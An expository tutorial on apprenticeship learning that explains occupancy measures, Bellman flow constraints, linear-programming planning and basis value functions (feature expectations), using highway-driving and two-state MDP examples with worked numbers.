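# Comparing policies with expert behaviour through occupancy measures and basis value functions

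## What is being compared when a policy is compared with an expert?

Apprenticeship learning is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that looks for ways of acting that earn as much numerical reward as possible over time. Normally the designer supplies the reward. In apprenticeship learning, the designer instead supplies examples of an expert at work, and the learner has to do about as well as the expert, or better, by a standard the designer cannot state. Before choosing a method, we therefore have to decide what to measure to tell whether the learner has caught up.

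*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its example, as do several later papers. A driver trades off a safe following distance against speed, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could write down the exact weights for these goals. In a footnote they grant that the true reward may be easy to state in English (for instance, "personal happiness"), but computing a number for happiness from the positions of cars is difficult. In practice, engineers guess a reward, watch what the robot does, adjust the numbers and try again, which is much harder than demonstrating how to drive.

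### The highway as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step decisions. On the highway, a state describes the car's lane, its speed and the positions of nearby cars at one moment. An action is something the driver can do at that moment, such as steering into the left lane. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every combination of state and action, which accounts for uncertainty about the road, such as whether the car in front will brake. A start distribution gives the chance of beginning in each state. An MDP also has a reward, which assigns a number to each state and action, and a discount factor, gamma (γ), which is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything that affects what happens next.

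Abbeel and Ng's simulator was a small MDP of this kind. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and the simulation ran at ten steps a second. Three of the five actions steered the car to one of the lanes, and the other two drove it off the road, parallel to it, on the left or the right. Because the car could not slow down, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash.

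A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action. A stationary policy looks only at the current state. The value of a policy π is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The state and action at each step are s and a, and E is the average over the random start, the traffic and the policy's own choices. Discounting keeps the endless sum finite and makes near rewards count more than distant ones. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, as much as the same reward now, and the weights on all steps add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

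Demonstrations are recordings of the states an expert passes through, usually with the actions taken. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of the two authors drove the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, recording 1,200 samples each time. The word "expert" does not imply good driving here, since one style put avoiding collisions first and another consisted of hitting as many cars as possible. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert is trying to maximise some reward, but not that the expert succeeds.

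The apprenticeship problem is an MDP with the reward removed and expert demonstrations added. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, write its goal as V(π_A) ≥ V(π_E), where π_A is the apprentice's policy and π_E the expert's. They point out that the apprentice's policy can be very different from the expert's. Neither side of the inequality can be computed without the reward, so researchers have used three observable or inferable substitutes for V: the actions chosen in each state, the reward each policy seems to optimize, and the states and actions each policy visits.

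### Comparing actions

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action in each demonstrated state. The learner doesn't have to act in the environment during training or know the transition probabilities. It does well on this comparison if it does what the expert did in the states the expert visited.

Supervised learning assumes that the cases met in use come from the same distribution as the training cases. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2022), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, note that this assumption fails in driving, and that one error can then lead to others. This happens because the learner's actions determine which states it meets next.

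A toy example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are two states, on the road and on the verge, every drive starts on the road, and γ = 0.99. The expert always stays on the road, so the demonstrations don't show what to do on the verge. Two learners copy the expert in 99% of steps on the road and drift onto the verge in the other 1%. Their behaviour on the verge depends on incidental details of training. One steers back onto the road at the next step, and the other stays on the verge permanently.

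| Driver | Agreement with the expert on the road | Discounted steps on the road | Discounted steps on the verge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Learner that steers back | 99% | 99.0 | 1.0 |
| Learner that stays on the verge | 99% | 50.3 | 49.7 |

The chance that this learner is still on the road after t steps is 0.99 to the power t. Discounting multiplies that by another 0.99 to the power t, so the total over all steps is 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50.3. Both learners would get the same score when tested on the expert's data, though one of them spends about half its discounted time on the grass.

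Real learners usually fall between that one and the one that steers back every time. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the usual pattern, called covariate shift, in which a small error takes the learner into states that are rare in the data, its accuracy falls there, and the next error takes it further away. For imitation-trained policies that output several actions at a time, *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked whether an error in one action grew or shrank over the following steps. States where errors clearly shrank were uncommon, and growth was common among the states with a clear result. The rate also varied a lot from state to state and with the length of the window, so no single number describes how fast errors compound. The paper recommends training recovery explicitly rather than expecting it from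 standard imitation.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven driving planners. Each planner has an error, which is the distance between its planned path and the recorded one, and a score for driving in a simulator. The planner with the smallest error, UniAD (0.73), had the second-worst driving score, 37.72. The best driver, Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.89 with an error of 0.92. Across all seven, lower error tended to go with better driving, but the rank correlation of −0.36 was nowhere near statistical significance. Seven planners are too few to show that closeness to the recorded path is uninformative, but these results do show that it can mislead badly. Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason the two measures disagree is that small deviations build up as the planner drives, though they did not isolate this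 effect.

Comparing actions can also be too harsh. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that two expert driving systems, PDM-Lite and Think2Drive, brake at markedly different points along the same route. Each would seem to be making mistakes if it were judged by its agreement with the other. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), lists both faults among the reasons that scores against recorded driving disagree with scores from actual driving. Scoring against recorded driving tests a planner on the expert's states rather than on its own, and it often penalises valid alternatives.

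### Comparing rewards

If comparing actions is too superficial, one might ask what the expert was trying to achieve. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In apprenticeship learning, optimality is often an idealisation, as the five driving styles suggest.

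A reward is attractive because it covers situations the expert never met. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. If the robot copies actions, it may learn to turn right at a certain junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never passed. It can plan its own route if it instead learns a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs. They add that a policy suited to the expert may not suit a robot whose body moves differently, whereas the reward might still apply. Abbeel and Ng point out that the whole field of reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that the reward is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task.

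But an analyst can't observe a reward directly and has to infer it from behaviour, and the same behaviour is consistent with many rewards. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since every policy is then optimal. A driver who spends two minutes in the right-hand lane may like that lane, dislike the others, or want the next exit, so an analyst could infer different rewards for two identical drivers.

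A second problem would remain even if the inference were perfect. Two drivers can want the same thing and differ greatly in how well they achieve it. A learner driver and the instructor may agree entirely about speed and safety, but the learner will still sometimes hit the barrier. Equal rewards therefore do not guarantee that V(π_A) ≥ V(π_E), and unequal estimates of the rewards do not rule it out. Abbeel and Ng say that their method does not necessarily recover the expert's reward, and that its performance does not depend on doing so.

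### Comparing where the driving leads

The remaining option is to compare which states and actions each driver ends up with, and how often. The last two columns of the table show this for the toy case, and they differ between the two learners that comparing actions could not tell apart. A policy's occupancy measure is the full list of its discounted visits, with one entry for each state-action pair.

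This comparison is harder to make because it requires either known transition probabilities or a learner that drives, in a simulator or on a road, so that its visits can be counted. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that adversarial methods that match the expert's occupancy measure rely on interaction with the environment. Behaviour cloning needs no such interaction, which is an advantage where trial drives are dangerous or expensive.

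Comparing visits state by state is also too strict. For example, suppose an expert and a learner both start in the middle lane of an empty three-lane highway. The expert moves to the left lane and the learner to the right, and both drive equally fast. Their first actions differ, and they have no states in common from then on. But if the reward depends only on speed, collisions and leaving the road, they earn exactly the same reward. We can conclude this by knowing which things the reward depends on, without knowing how much each of them counts.

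### The assumption about the reward

The methods in this line of work therefore start from an assumption. The true reward is a weighted sum of k known functions of state and action, and only the weights are unknown:

R(s, a) = w₁R¹(s, a) + w₂R²(s, a) + … + w_kR^k(s, a)

The superscripts are labels, not powers. The known functions are the basis reward functions, or features. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* uses three for a highway simulator. The collision feature is 0 if the car is touching another car and 1/2 otherwise. The off-road feature is 0 if the car is on the grass and 1/2 otherwise. The speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three possible speeds.

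Whether driving at top speed while scraping another car is better than driving slowly with nothing nearby depends on the weights given to the features. With weights of 0.6 on collisions and 0.2 each on speed and staying on the road, the scrape earns a reward of 0.3 and the slow driving 0.5. With 0.8 on speed and 0.1 on each of the others, the scrape earns 0.85 and the slow driving still earns 0.5. Two people could therefore agree on every feature value and disagree about which moment was better driving. The weights are unknown, and the demonstrations have to make up for that. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, as assumed, a policy's visits affect its value only through the discounted total of each feature. These totals are the policy's basis values, so comparing it with the expert means comparing k numbers, one for each feature.

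The case for the assumption is mostly that people find it easier to say what matters than how much it matters. Syed and colleagues think it plausible that a driver's reward depends on just a few key properties, such as the car's speed, the positions of other cars and the terrain. Kamoutsi and colleagues give the same argument and add that the desirable weighting of such properties is missing in practice. Almost everyone would say that collisions matter in driving, but hardly anyone could say how many seconds saved are worth a slightly higher chance of one.

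It is still an assumption, and its strength depends on how many features are listed. Abbeel and Ng observe that any reward fits if every state-action pair has its own feature, so the assumption cannot then be false. But Syed and colleagues point out that the apprentice then has essentially no information about which policies are better than others. Listing only a single feature amounts to knowing the reward already. Useful lists lie between these extremes, and for them the assumption can fail.

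*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) includes a highway task in which the car should go as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of the traffic when it is within two car lengths of a police car. No weighted sum of speed and distance to the police car expresses that rule, because whether speed is good or bad depends on the distance. Methods that assumed a linear reward did worse on this task than those that did not. However, the formula only requires the reward to be linear in the features, and a feature can be any function of the state. If someone thought to add a feature that equals 1 when the car is speeding near the police and 0 otherwise, a weighted sum could penalise exactly that behaviour.

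## What is an occupancy measure, and which ones can a policy produce?

The table of drivers on the road and the verge listed discounted steps for each state. An occupancy measure is more detailed, because it also separates the actions taken in each state. For a policy π, the entry for state s and action a is

x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where t runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each step we take the probability that the policy is in s and takes a, multiply it by γ to the power t, and add up the results. The sum is the expected discounted number of visits to the pair (s, a).

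A small example MDP has two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, "go" moves it to the other state, and neither action fails. Every run starts in A, and γ = 0.9. If the agent always stays, it visits (A, stay) at every step, so that entry is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and the other three are 0. If it moves to B at the first step and then stays there, it visits (A, go) once at full weight, so that entry is 1, and (B, stay) at every later step, so that entry is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. In both cases the entries add up to 10, or 1/(1 − γ), because the agent makes one visit per step.

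To get a policy's value from its occupancy measure, we multiply each entry by the reward for that pair and add:

V(π) = Σ R(s, a) x(s, a), summed over all pairs

This is the discounted total from the previous section, with its terms grouped by pair instead of by step. The RL Theory lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* work through nearly the same two-state MDP, with a reward of 1 for staying in A and 1/2 for everything else. With those rewards, always staying in A is worth 10, and going to B and staying there is worth 5. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008) note in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* that two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value for every reward function, so we can tell that they are equally good without knowing the reward.

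### Two other conventions

Many papers multiply every entry by 1 − γ so that the list adds up to 1 and forms a probability distribution. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, use this form. If a run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, the rescaled entry for (s, a) is the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at the last step. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same idea as averaging over time with a geometric distribution. The scale does not affect which policy is better, but it changes the size of any error. With γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.01 between two rescaled occupancies is a gap of one discounted step in the original units.

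Some problems have runs of a fixed length L, like a game that restarts after a set number of moves. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Markov Decision Process Using Linear Programming* (Leon and Etesami, 2023) treats this case without discounting, since a finite sum doesn't need it. The step number is part of the state, so each state can occur at only one step. The entries of the occupancy measure are then ordinary probabilities, which add up to 1 at each step and to L over the run. Each entry also specifies the next state, so the transition probabilities can be recovered from the occupancy measure, which helps when the learner doesn't know them in advance.

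### The Bellman flow constraints

Not every list of non-negative numbers with the right total is an occupancy measure. For example, a list with 5 for (A, stay), 5 for (A, go) and 0 for both actions in B has the right total of 10. No policy can produce it, because an agent that goes from A arrives in B and must take an action there.

The general rule follows from asking how the agent can come to be in a state s. Either it started there, with probability α(s), or it arrived from wherever it was one step earlier. The probability of being in s at step t + 1 is the sum, over every pair (s′, a′), of the probability of that pair at step t times the chance P(s | s′, a′) that it leads to s. If we multiply by γ to the power t + 1 and add over all t, the right-hand side becomes γ times a weighted sum of occupancies. Adding the possible starts at step 0 gives

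Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′), for every state s

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′, a′). These equations, together with x(s, a) ≥ 0, are the Bellman flow constraints. In the example there are two equations:

x(A, stay) + x(A, go) = 1 + 0.9 [x(A, stay) + x(B, go)]

x(B, stay) + x(B, go) = 0.9 [x(A, go) + x(B, stay)]

The impossible list does not satisfy the equation for A, because the left side is 10 and the right side is only 5.5. The policy that goes to B and stays there satisfies both equations, which become 1 = 1 for A and 9 = 0.9 × 10 for B.

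If we add the equations for all states, every discounted arrival appears once, so the total T satisfies T = 1 + γT. This gives T = 1/(1 − γ), so we don't need a separate constraint on the total.

### From an occupancy measure back to a policy

The flow constraints are necessary, since the derivation applies to any policy. They are also sufficient. Syed and colleagues prove that every x satisfying them is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, and that the policy is

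π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ x(s, a)

This is the share of visits to s on which the agent takes a. They also prove the converse, that the occupancy measure of any stationary policy satisfies the constraints and that dividing it in this way recovers the policy.

Conversely, the occupancy measure of a stationary policy satisfies the constraints, as shown above. The policy takes action a with the same probability π(a | s) on every visit to s, so its discounted visits to (s, a) are π(a | s) times its discounted visits to s. Dividing the first by the second gives π(a | s).

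For the other half, we start with some x that satisfies the constraints, obtain π from it by division, and let y be the occupancy measure that π really has. We need to show that y equals x. Since x(s, a) is π(a | s) times the total for s, and the flow constraint gives another expression for that total,

x(s, a) = π(a | s) [α(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)]

By the converse, y satisfies the same equations. Let d = x − y. The start probabilities cancel, which leaves

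d(s, a) = γ π(a | s) Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

We now take absolute values and sum over every state and action. The transition probabilities out of each state-action pair sum to 1, as do the action probabilities in each state, so the sum of |d(s, a)| is at most γ times itself. Because γ is less than 1, that sum must be 0, and x and y are identical. Syed and colleagues reach this conclusion using a standard result about strictly diagonally dominant matrices, and their argument also depends on γ being less than 1.

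The proof needs the flow constraints. Ko and colleagues apply the division to any non-negative list, and it always yields a policy, but if the list violates the constraints, the policy's visits won't match it. For example, the impossible list of two 5s yields a policy that stays in A half the time. The list has no visits to B to divide, so under Ko and colleagues' rule the policy chooses evenly between the two actions there. It then makes 2.75 discounted visits to each action in A and 2.25 to each action in B, whereas the list has 5 and 0.

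### States the policy never visits

In a state with no visits, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, and any choice of action will do, because the equations in the proof still hold with both sides equal to 0. RL Theory uses an arbitrary fixed distribution there instead of choosing evenly. In the example, a policy that stays in A has the entries 10, 0, 0, 0 whether it would stay in B or go back, so two different policies share one occupancy measure. Two stationary policies with the same occupancy measure can differ only in states that neither reaches. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every state has some chance of being the start. Every policy then reaches every state, so each occupancy measure has exactly one stationary policy.

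A choice in a state the agent never reaches doesn't matter as long as the match is exact and the starting conditions stay the same. When the match is only approximate, the choice can matter a great deal, as it did for the two learners that drifted onto the verge.

### Turning a mixed policy into a stationary one

Suppose the agent flips a fair coin before the run starts. On heads it always stays in A, and on tails it goes to B and stays there. This is a mixed policy, since the agent follows the chosen policy throughout the run. Its expected visits are the average of the two policies' occupancy measures: 5 for (A, stay), 0.5 for (A, go) and 4.5 for (B, stay). These numbers satisfy the flow constraints (5.5 = 1 + 4.5 for A, and 4.5 = 0.9 × 5 for B), so some stationary policy has this same occupancy measure.

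That policy stays in A with probability 5/5.5, or 10/11, and always stays once it is in B. The probability in A is higher than 1/2 because the agent spends 10 discounted steps there after heads and only 1 after tails. So if we look at the mixed policy at a moment when it is in A, giving earlier moments more weight, the odds are ten to one that the coin came up heads and the agent is about to stay. A policy that stays in A with probability 1/2 in effect flips a new coin at every step, and it soon leaves.

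| Policy | (A, stay) | (A, go) | (B, stay) | (B, go) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Go, then stay in B | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Always go | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 5 |
| Coin flip at the start between the first two | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| In A, stay with probability 10/11; in B, stay | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| In A, stay with probability 1/2; in B, stay | 0.91 | 0.91 | 8.18 | 0 | 5.45 |

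The values use a reward of 1 for staying in A and 1/2 for everything else. The figure of 10/11 also depends on the discount factor γ. For this coin flip, the general formula is 1/(2 − γ), which gives 2/3 when γ = 0.5. When γ = 0, only the first step counts, and the formula gives 1/2.

The same method converts any mixed policy. If it picks policy j with probability λⱼ, and that policy has occupancy measure xⱼ, we average the occupancies with those weights and then divide:

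π(a | s) = Σⱼ λⱼ xⱼ(s, a) / Σₐ Σⱼ λⱼ xⱼ(s, a)

This works because the flow constraints are linear. Each xⱼ satisfies them with the same start distribution, so their weighted average does too, and the theorem gives the corresponding policy. Averaging the action probabilities instead would be wrong, and in the example would give 1/2. Syed and colleagues point out that the conversion applies to the mixed policies that earlier apprenticeship algorithms return, if we can compute the occupancy measure of each component. They prefer stationary policies because these are simpler to describe and prescribe more natural behaviour than a mixed policy, which might, for example, choose at random each morning whether to drive cautiously or recklessly.

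### Policies with a memory

The initial coin flip can also be removed in another way. Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, observe that for any random choice made at the start, there is a single rule that gives the whole process the same probabilities. In the example, the rule is to stay with probability 1/2 at the first step and with certainty at every later step. Each run is then as likely as under the mixed policy, but the agent has to know which step it is at. The finite-horizon occupancy measure records each step separately, so dividing its entries would recover this rule. The discounted measure adds all the steps together, so the same division gives a probability of staying of 10/11 at every step. The agent then doesn't need to know the step, but this policy matches only the expected visits, and its individual runs can look quite different.

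A policy could use its memory in much more complicated ways, such as counting or responding to its entire history, but this does not enlarge the set of possible occupancy measures. We derived the flow constraints from how the world moves from one state to the next, without assuming anything about how the agent chooses its actions. The constraints therefore hold for every policy, with or without memory, and dividing each entry by the total for its state gives a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure.

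Take an agent that stays in A for two steps, goes to B on the third, and then stays there. Its discounted visits are 1.9 to (A, stay), 0.81 to (A, go) and 7.29 to (B, stay). The equivalent stationary policy stays in A with probability 1.9/2.71, or about 0.70. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, use a similar example in which the agent repeats one action n times and then ends the run. They stress that runs always have the same length under the original policy but vary randomly in length under its stationary equivalent.

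The equivalent policy also depends on where runs start, as RL Theory notes. Suppose an agent goes at the first step and then stays wherever it lands. If it starts in A, the equivalent stationary policy has to go in A. If it starts in B, the agent returns to A and remains there, so the equivalent policy has to stay in A. No single stationary policy fits both cases, but if half the runs start in each state, a policy that stays with probability 0.9 in both states fits the average occupancy measure.

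Laroche and colleagues write that the result for finite, discounted MDPs appeared in unpublished lecture notes and that they knew of no formal proof. The result seems to be older, since *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits a proof to a 1988 paper by Borkar, and Denardo and colleagues already called the finite case well known in 2008. Laroche and colleagues contribute a more general theorem, which covers infinite state and action spaces and problems with no discounting. It requires the occupancy measure to be σ-finite, which means that one can divide the state-action space into countably many pieces, each with a finite expected number of visits. This is always true when γ is below 1.

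### The shape of the set

The possible occupancy measures are exactly the non-negative solutions of a set of linear equations. Each equation restricts them to a flat slice of the space of lists, and each non-negativity requirement removes everything on one side of a flat boundary. The set is bounded because the entries are non-negative and sum to 1/(1 − γ). It is therefore a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Each point on such a segment is the occupancy measure of a mixed policy.

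The example has four entries and two equations, so its polytope is two-dimensional. It is a triangle whose corners are the occupancy measures of the first three policies in the table. The coin flip's occupancy measure lies halfway along one side. There are four deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, but two of them never leave A and so share a corner.

The corners always come from deterministic policies. Suppose a policy randomises in some state that it visits. Denardo and colleagues show how to write its occupancy measure as a weighted average of the occupancy measures of policies that each take one fixed action in that state and otherwise behave as before. The weight for an action is the original policy's visits to that state and action, divided by the visits to the state under the policy that always takes the action. For the 10/11 policy in state A,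 the weight on always staying is 5/10 and the weight on going is 0.5/1. Both equal 1/2, as with the fair coin. A point that can be split this way lies between other points of the polytope, so it can't be a corner.

Conversely, every deterministic policy has an occupancy measure at a corner. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves this by supposing that the measure lies strictly between two different occupancy measures, y and z. Both must be 0 wherever the original measure is 0, because neither can be negative and their weighted average is 0. The policies that produce y and z therefore visit only states that the original policy visits, and take the same actions there. This makes y and z equal, which contradicts the assumption that they are different.

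Repeated splitting breaks any policy into a mixture of deterministic ones. Denardo and colleagues prove that the number required is at most the number of actions in use, minus the number of states visited, plus one. The 10/11 policy uses three actions in two states, so two deterministic policies suffice. A policy that randomises between two actions in each of 1,000 states needs at most 1,001 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ available combinations, and these can be ordered so that each differs from the next in a single state. Part of this result holds with infinitely many states. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that finite mixtures of deterministic stationary policies still suffice in MDPs with general state spaces whose runs eventually end.

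### Planning as a linear program

The value of a policy is a weighted sum of its occupancies, with the rewards as weights, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the polytope. Halfway between the occupancy measures for always staying in A (value 10) and going to B to stay (value 5), the value is 7.5. But the value is not linear in the action probabilities. As the probability of staying in A rises from 0 to 1/2, the value rises only from 5 to 5.45, and nearly all of the remaining gain comes as the probability approaches 1. Milosevic and Scherf note that when a neural network represents the policy, the relation between its parameters and the occupancy measure is highly non-convex, so the value being linear in the occupancies does not make training simple.

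When the number of states is manageable, we can work with the occupancies directly. Finding the best policy then means choosing x to maximise

Σ R(s, a) x(s, a), subject to the Bellman flow constraints

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum under linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves such problems efficiently, and we then obtain an optimal policy from the solution by division. For an MDP with 1,000 states and five actions, a direct search would have to cover 5¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies, a number with 699 digits, while the linear program has 5,000 unknowns and 1,000 equations.

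The idea goes back to the economist Alan Manne, whose *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models* (1959) introduced unknowns xᵢⱼ for the joint probability that the state is i and the decision is j. The published article, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (Manne, 1960), illustrated the method with inventory control. Manne thought the method might be an efficient alternative to Bellman's approach, which works out the value of each state from the values of its successors. Either way, he found it interesting that dynamic programming and linear programming, traditionally distinct subjects, were so closely related. His formulation concerned long-run behaviour in a steady state, and d'Epenoux published a linear program for discounted rewards, also in 1960. Later papers usually cite Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook *Markov Decision Processes* for the discounted version, which is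 the dual of a linear program whose unknowns are the values of the states.

If a linear program over a polytope has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner, so for any reward, some deterministic policy is optimal. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a companion note to Manne's article, proves the corresponding result for his problem from the properties of linear programs. In the discounted case, the result also follows from a short counting argument. A corner has no more positive entries than there are equations, and there is one equation for each state. If every state has some chance of being the start, each state needs at least one positive entry. Each therefore has exactly one, and the policy always takes the same action in that state.

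When the designer adds requirements, there may no longer be an optimal policy that is deterministic. Suppose that the agent in the example must spend at least 4.5 discounted steps in B. Always staying in A is no longer allowed, and the best remaining point is halfway along the side of the triangle, with entries 5, 0.5 and 4.5. The stationary policy that stays in A with probability 10/11 is now optimal, and no deterministic policy that meets the requirement does as well. Denardo and colleagues show that with K such requirements, a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is enough to reach the optimum. Syed and colleagues add similar constraints to build their linear program for apprenticeship learning.

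All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are correct. Suppose that staying in A fails 10% of the time and leaves the agent in B, but the planner's model gives this failure zero probability. The planner calculates 10 visits to (A, stay) and a value of 10. In reality, the best policy returns from B immediately after each failure, and its value is about 9.59. The planner's occupancy measure satisfies the flow constraints for the wrong transition probabilities, and its value is higher than any policy can achieve in the real MDP. Zhao and colleagues met this problem when they planned with a learned transition model, and they added a penalty to the training objective for violating the true flow constraints. Leon and Etesami instead keep a range of transition probabilities that are plausible given the visits so far. They solve a linear program over all occupancy measures that are possible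 under some transition probabilities in that range, and narrow the range as the agent gathers more data.

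## What are basis values, and why is matching them enough?

A full occupancy measure contains more detail than we need to compare a learner with an expert. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, an agent moves around a 128 by 128 grid using four actions, so its occupancy measure has 65,536 entries. But the reward depends only on which of 64 square regions the agent is in. We can therefore work out how much reward a policy earns from its 64 basis values, each giving the discounted time it spends in one region.

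To get the i-th basis value of a policy π, we multiply each entry of its occupancy measure by the i-th basis reward for that pair and add:

Vⁱ(π) = Σ Rⁱ(s, a) x(s, a), summed over all pairs

This is the ordinary formula for a policy's value, with one basis reward in place of the true reward, so Vⁱ(π) is the value π would have if feature i were the whole reward. In the grid, feature i is 1 inside region i and 0 elsewhere, so Vⁱ(π) is the expected discounted number of steps the agent spends in region i.

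The true reward is a weighted sum of the basis rewards. If we substitute that sum into the formula for value, we get

V(π) = Σ [w₁R¹(s, a) + … + w_kR^k(s, a)] x(s, a)

The weights are the same for every state and action, so we can move them outside the sum over pairs. Each weight then multiplies one basis value:

V(π) = w₁V¹(π) + … + w_kV^k(π)

We can calculate the basis values without knowing the weights, and the occupancy measure affects the value only through these basis values.

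In the two-state example, let the first feature be 1 in A and 0 in B, and the second 1 in B and 0 in A. With γ = 0.9, always staying in A has basis values (10, 0), and going to B and staying there has (1, 9). If the weights are 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, the two policies are worth 8 and 2.6. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, they are worth 3 and 6.6, so the ranking reverses although the basis values are the same. (The reward in the earlier table, 1 for staying in A and 1/2 for everything else, is not a weighted sum of these two features, because it treats staying in A differently from leaving it.)

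### Names for the same quantity

Abbeel and Ng called the list of basis values the "feature expectations" of a policy. Syed and Schapire used the same term but warned that it is a somewhat misleading abbreviation for "expected, cumulative, discounted feature values". Each value is a total, although the term suggests an average. For features between 0 and 1, the upper limit of this total is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99 (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019, *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*).

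In 2008, Syed and colleagues renamed the features "basis reward functions" and their totals "basis value functions", explaining in a footnote that the new terms better convey the functions' purpose. Each basis reward could serve as the reward of an ordinary MDP, so any standard method for evaluating a policy also computes a basis value. Syed and Schapire note that solving k systems of linear equations gives all k basis values exactly.

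Other papers use different terms and definitions. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "expected feature counts". *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the feature count of one recorded run as the undiscounted sum of each feature over the states in the run, and averages these counts over the expert's runs. Neu and Okolo (2024), in *Offline RL via Feature-Occupancy Gradient Ascent*, use "feature occupancy" and multiply everything by 1 − γ, as many papers do with occupancy measures. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) explains that successor features are the same totals computed separately for each possible starting point. They matter when there are too many states to list. Some papers use costs instead of rewards, which reverses the direction of every comparison.

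### What the compression keeps and loses

Kamoutsi and colleagues write the basis values as the matrix product Φᵀx, where Φ is a table with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each feature, and x is the occupancy measure written as a column. This compresses a long list into a short one. Because the compression is linear, averaging two occupancy measures also averages their basis values. For example, flipping a fair coin at the start to choose between the two policies above gives basis values of (5.5, 4.5), halfway between (10, 0) and (1, 9).

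The polytope of occupancy measures therefore becomes a polytope with only k dimensions, which Zahavy and colleagues call the feature expectations polytope. Its corners come from deterministic policies. By Carathéodory's theorem, which Abbeel and Ng use, any point in this polytope is a weighted average of at most k + 1 corners. With ten features, a mixture of 11 deterministic policies can match the expert's basis values, however many states there are. Reproducing the expert's whole occupancy measure in an MDP with 1,000 states could take as many as 1,001 policies.

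In the two-state example, the agent is always in either A or B, so the two basis values always add up to 10. This flattens the triangle of occupancy measures into a line segment from (10, 0) to (1, 9). The third corner, which belongs to the policy that always goes, lands partway along the segment at about (5.26, 4.74). Many other policies land on the same point, including one that stays in A with probability 0.9 at each step and remains in B once it gets there.

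| Policy | (A, stay) | (A, go) | (B, stay) | (B, go) | "In A" | "In B" | "Go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 10 |
| In A, stay with probability 0.9; in B, stay | 4.74 | 0.53 | 4.74 | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.53 |

The two agents' expected discounted visits to A are exactly equal. The first agent is in A at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, with discount weights 1, 0.81, 0.81², .... The second is still in A at step t with probability 0.9 to the power t, which becomes 0.81 to the power t after discounting. Both sums are 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26.

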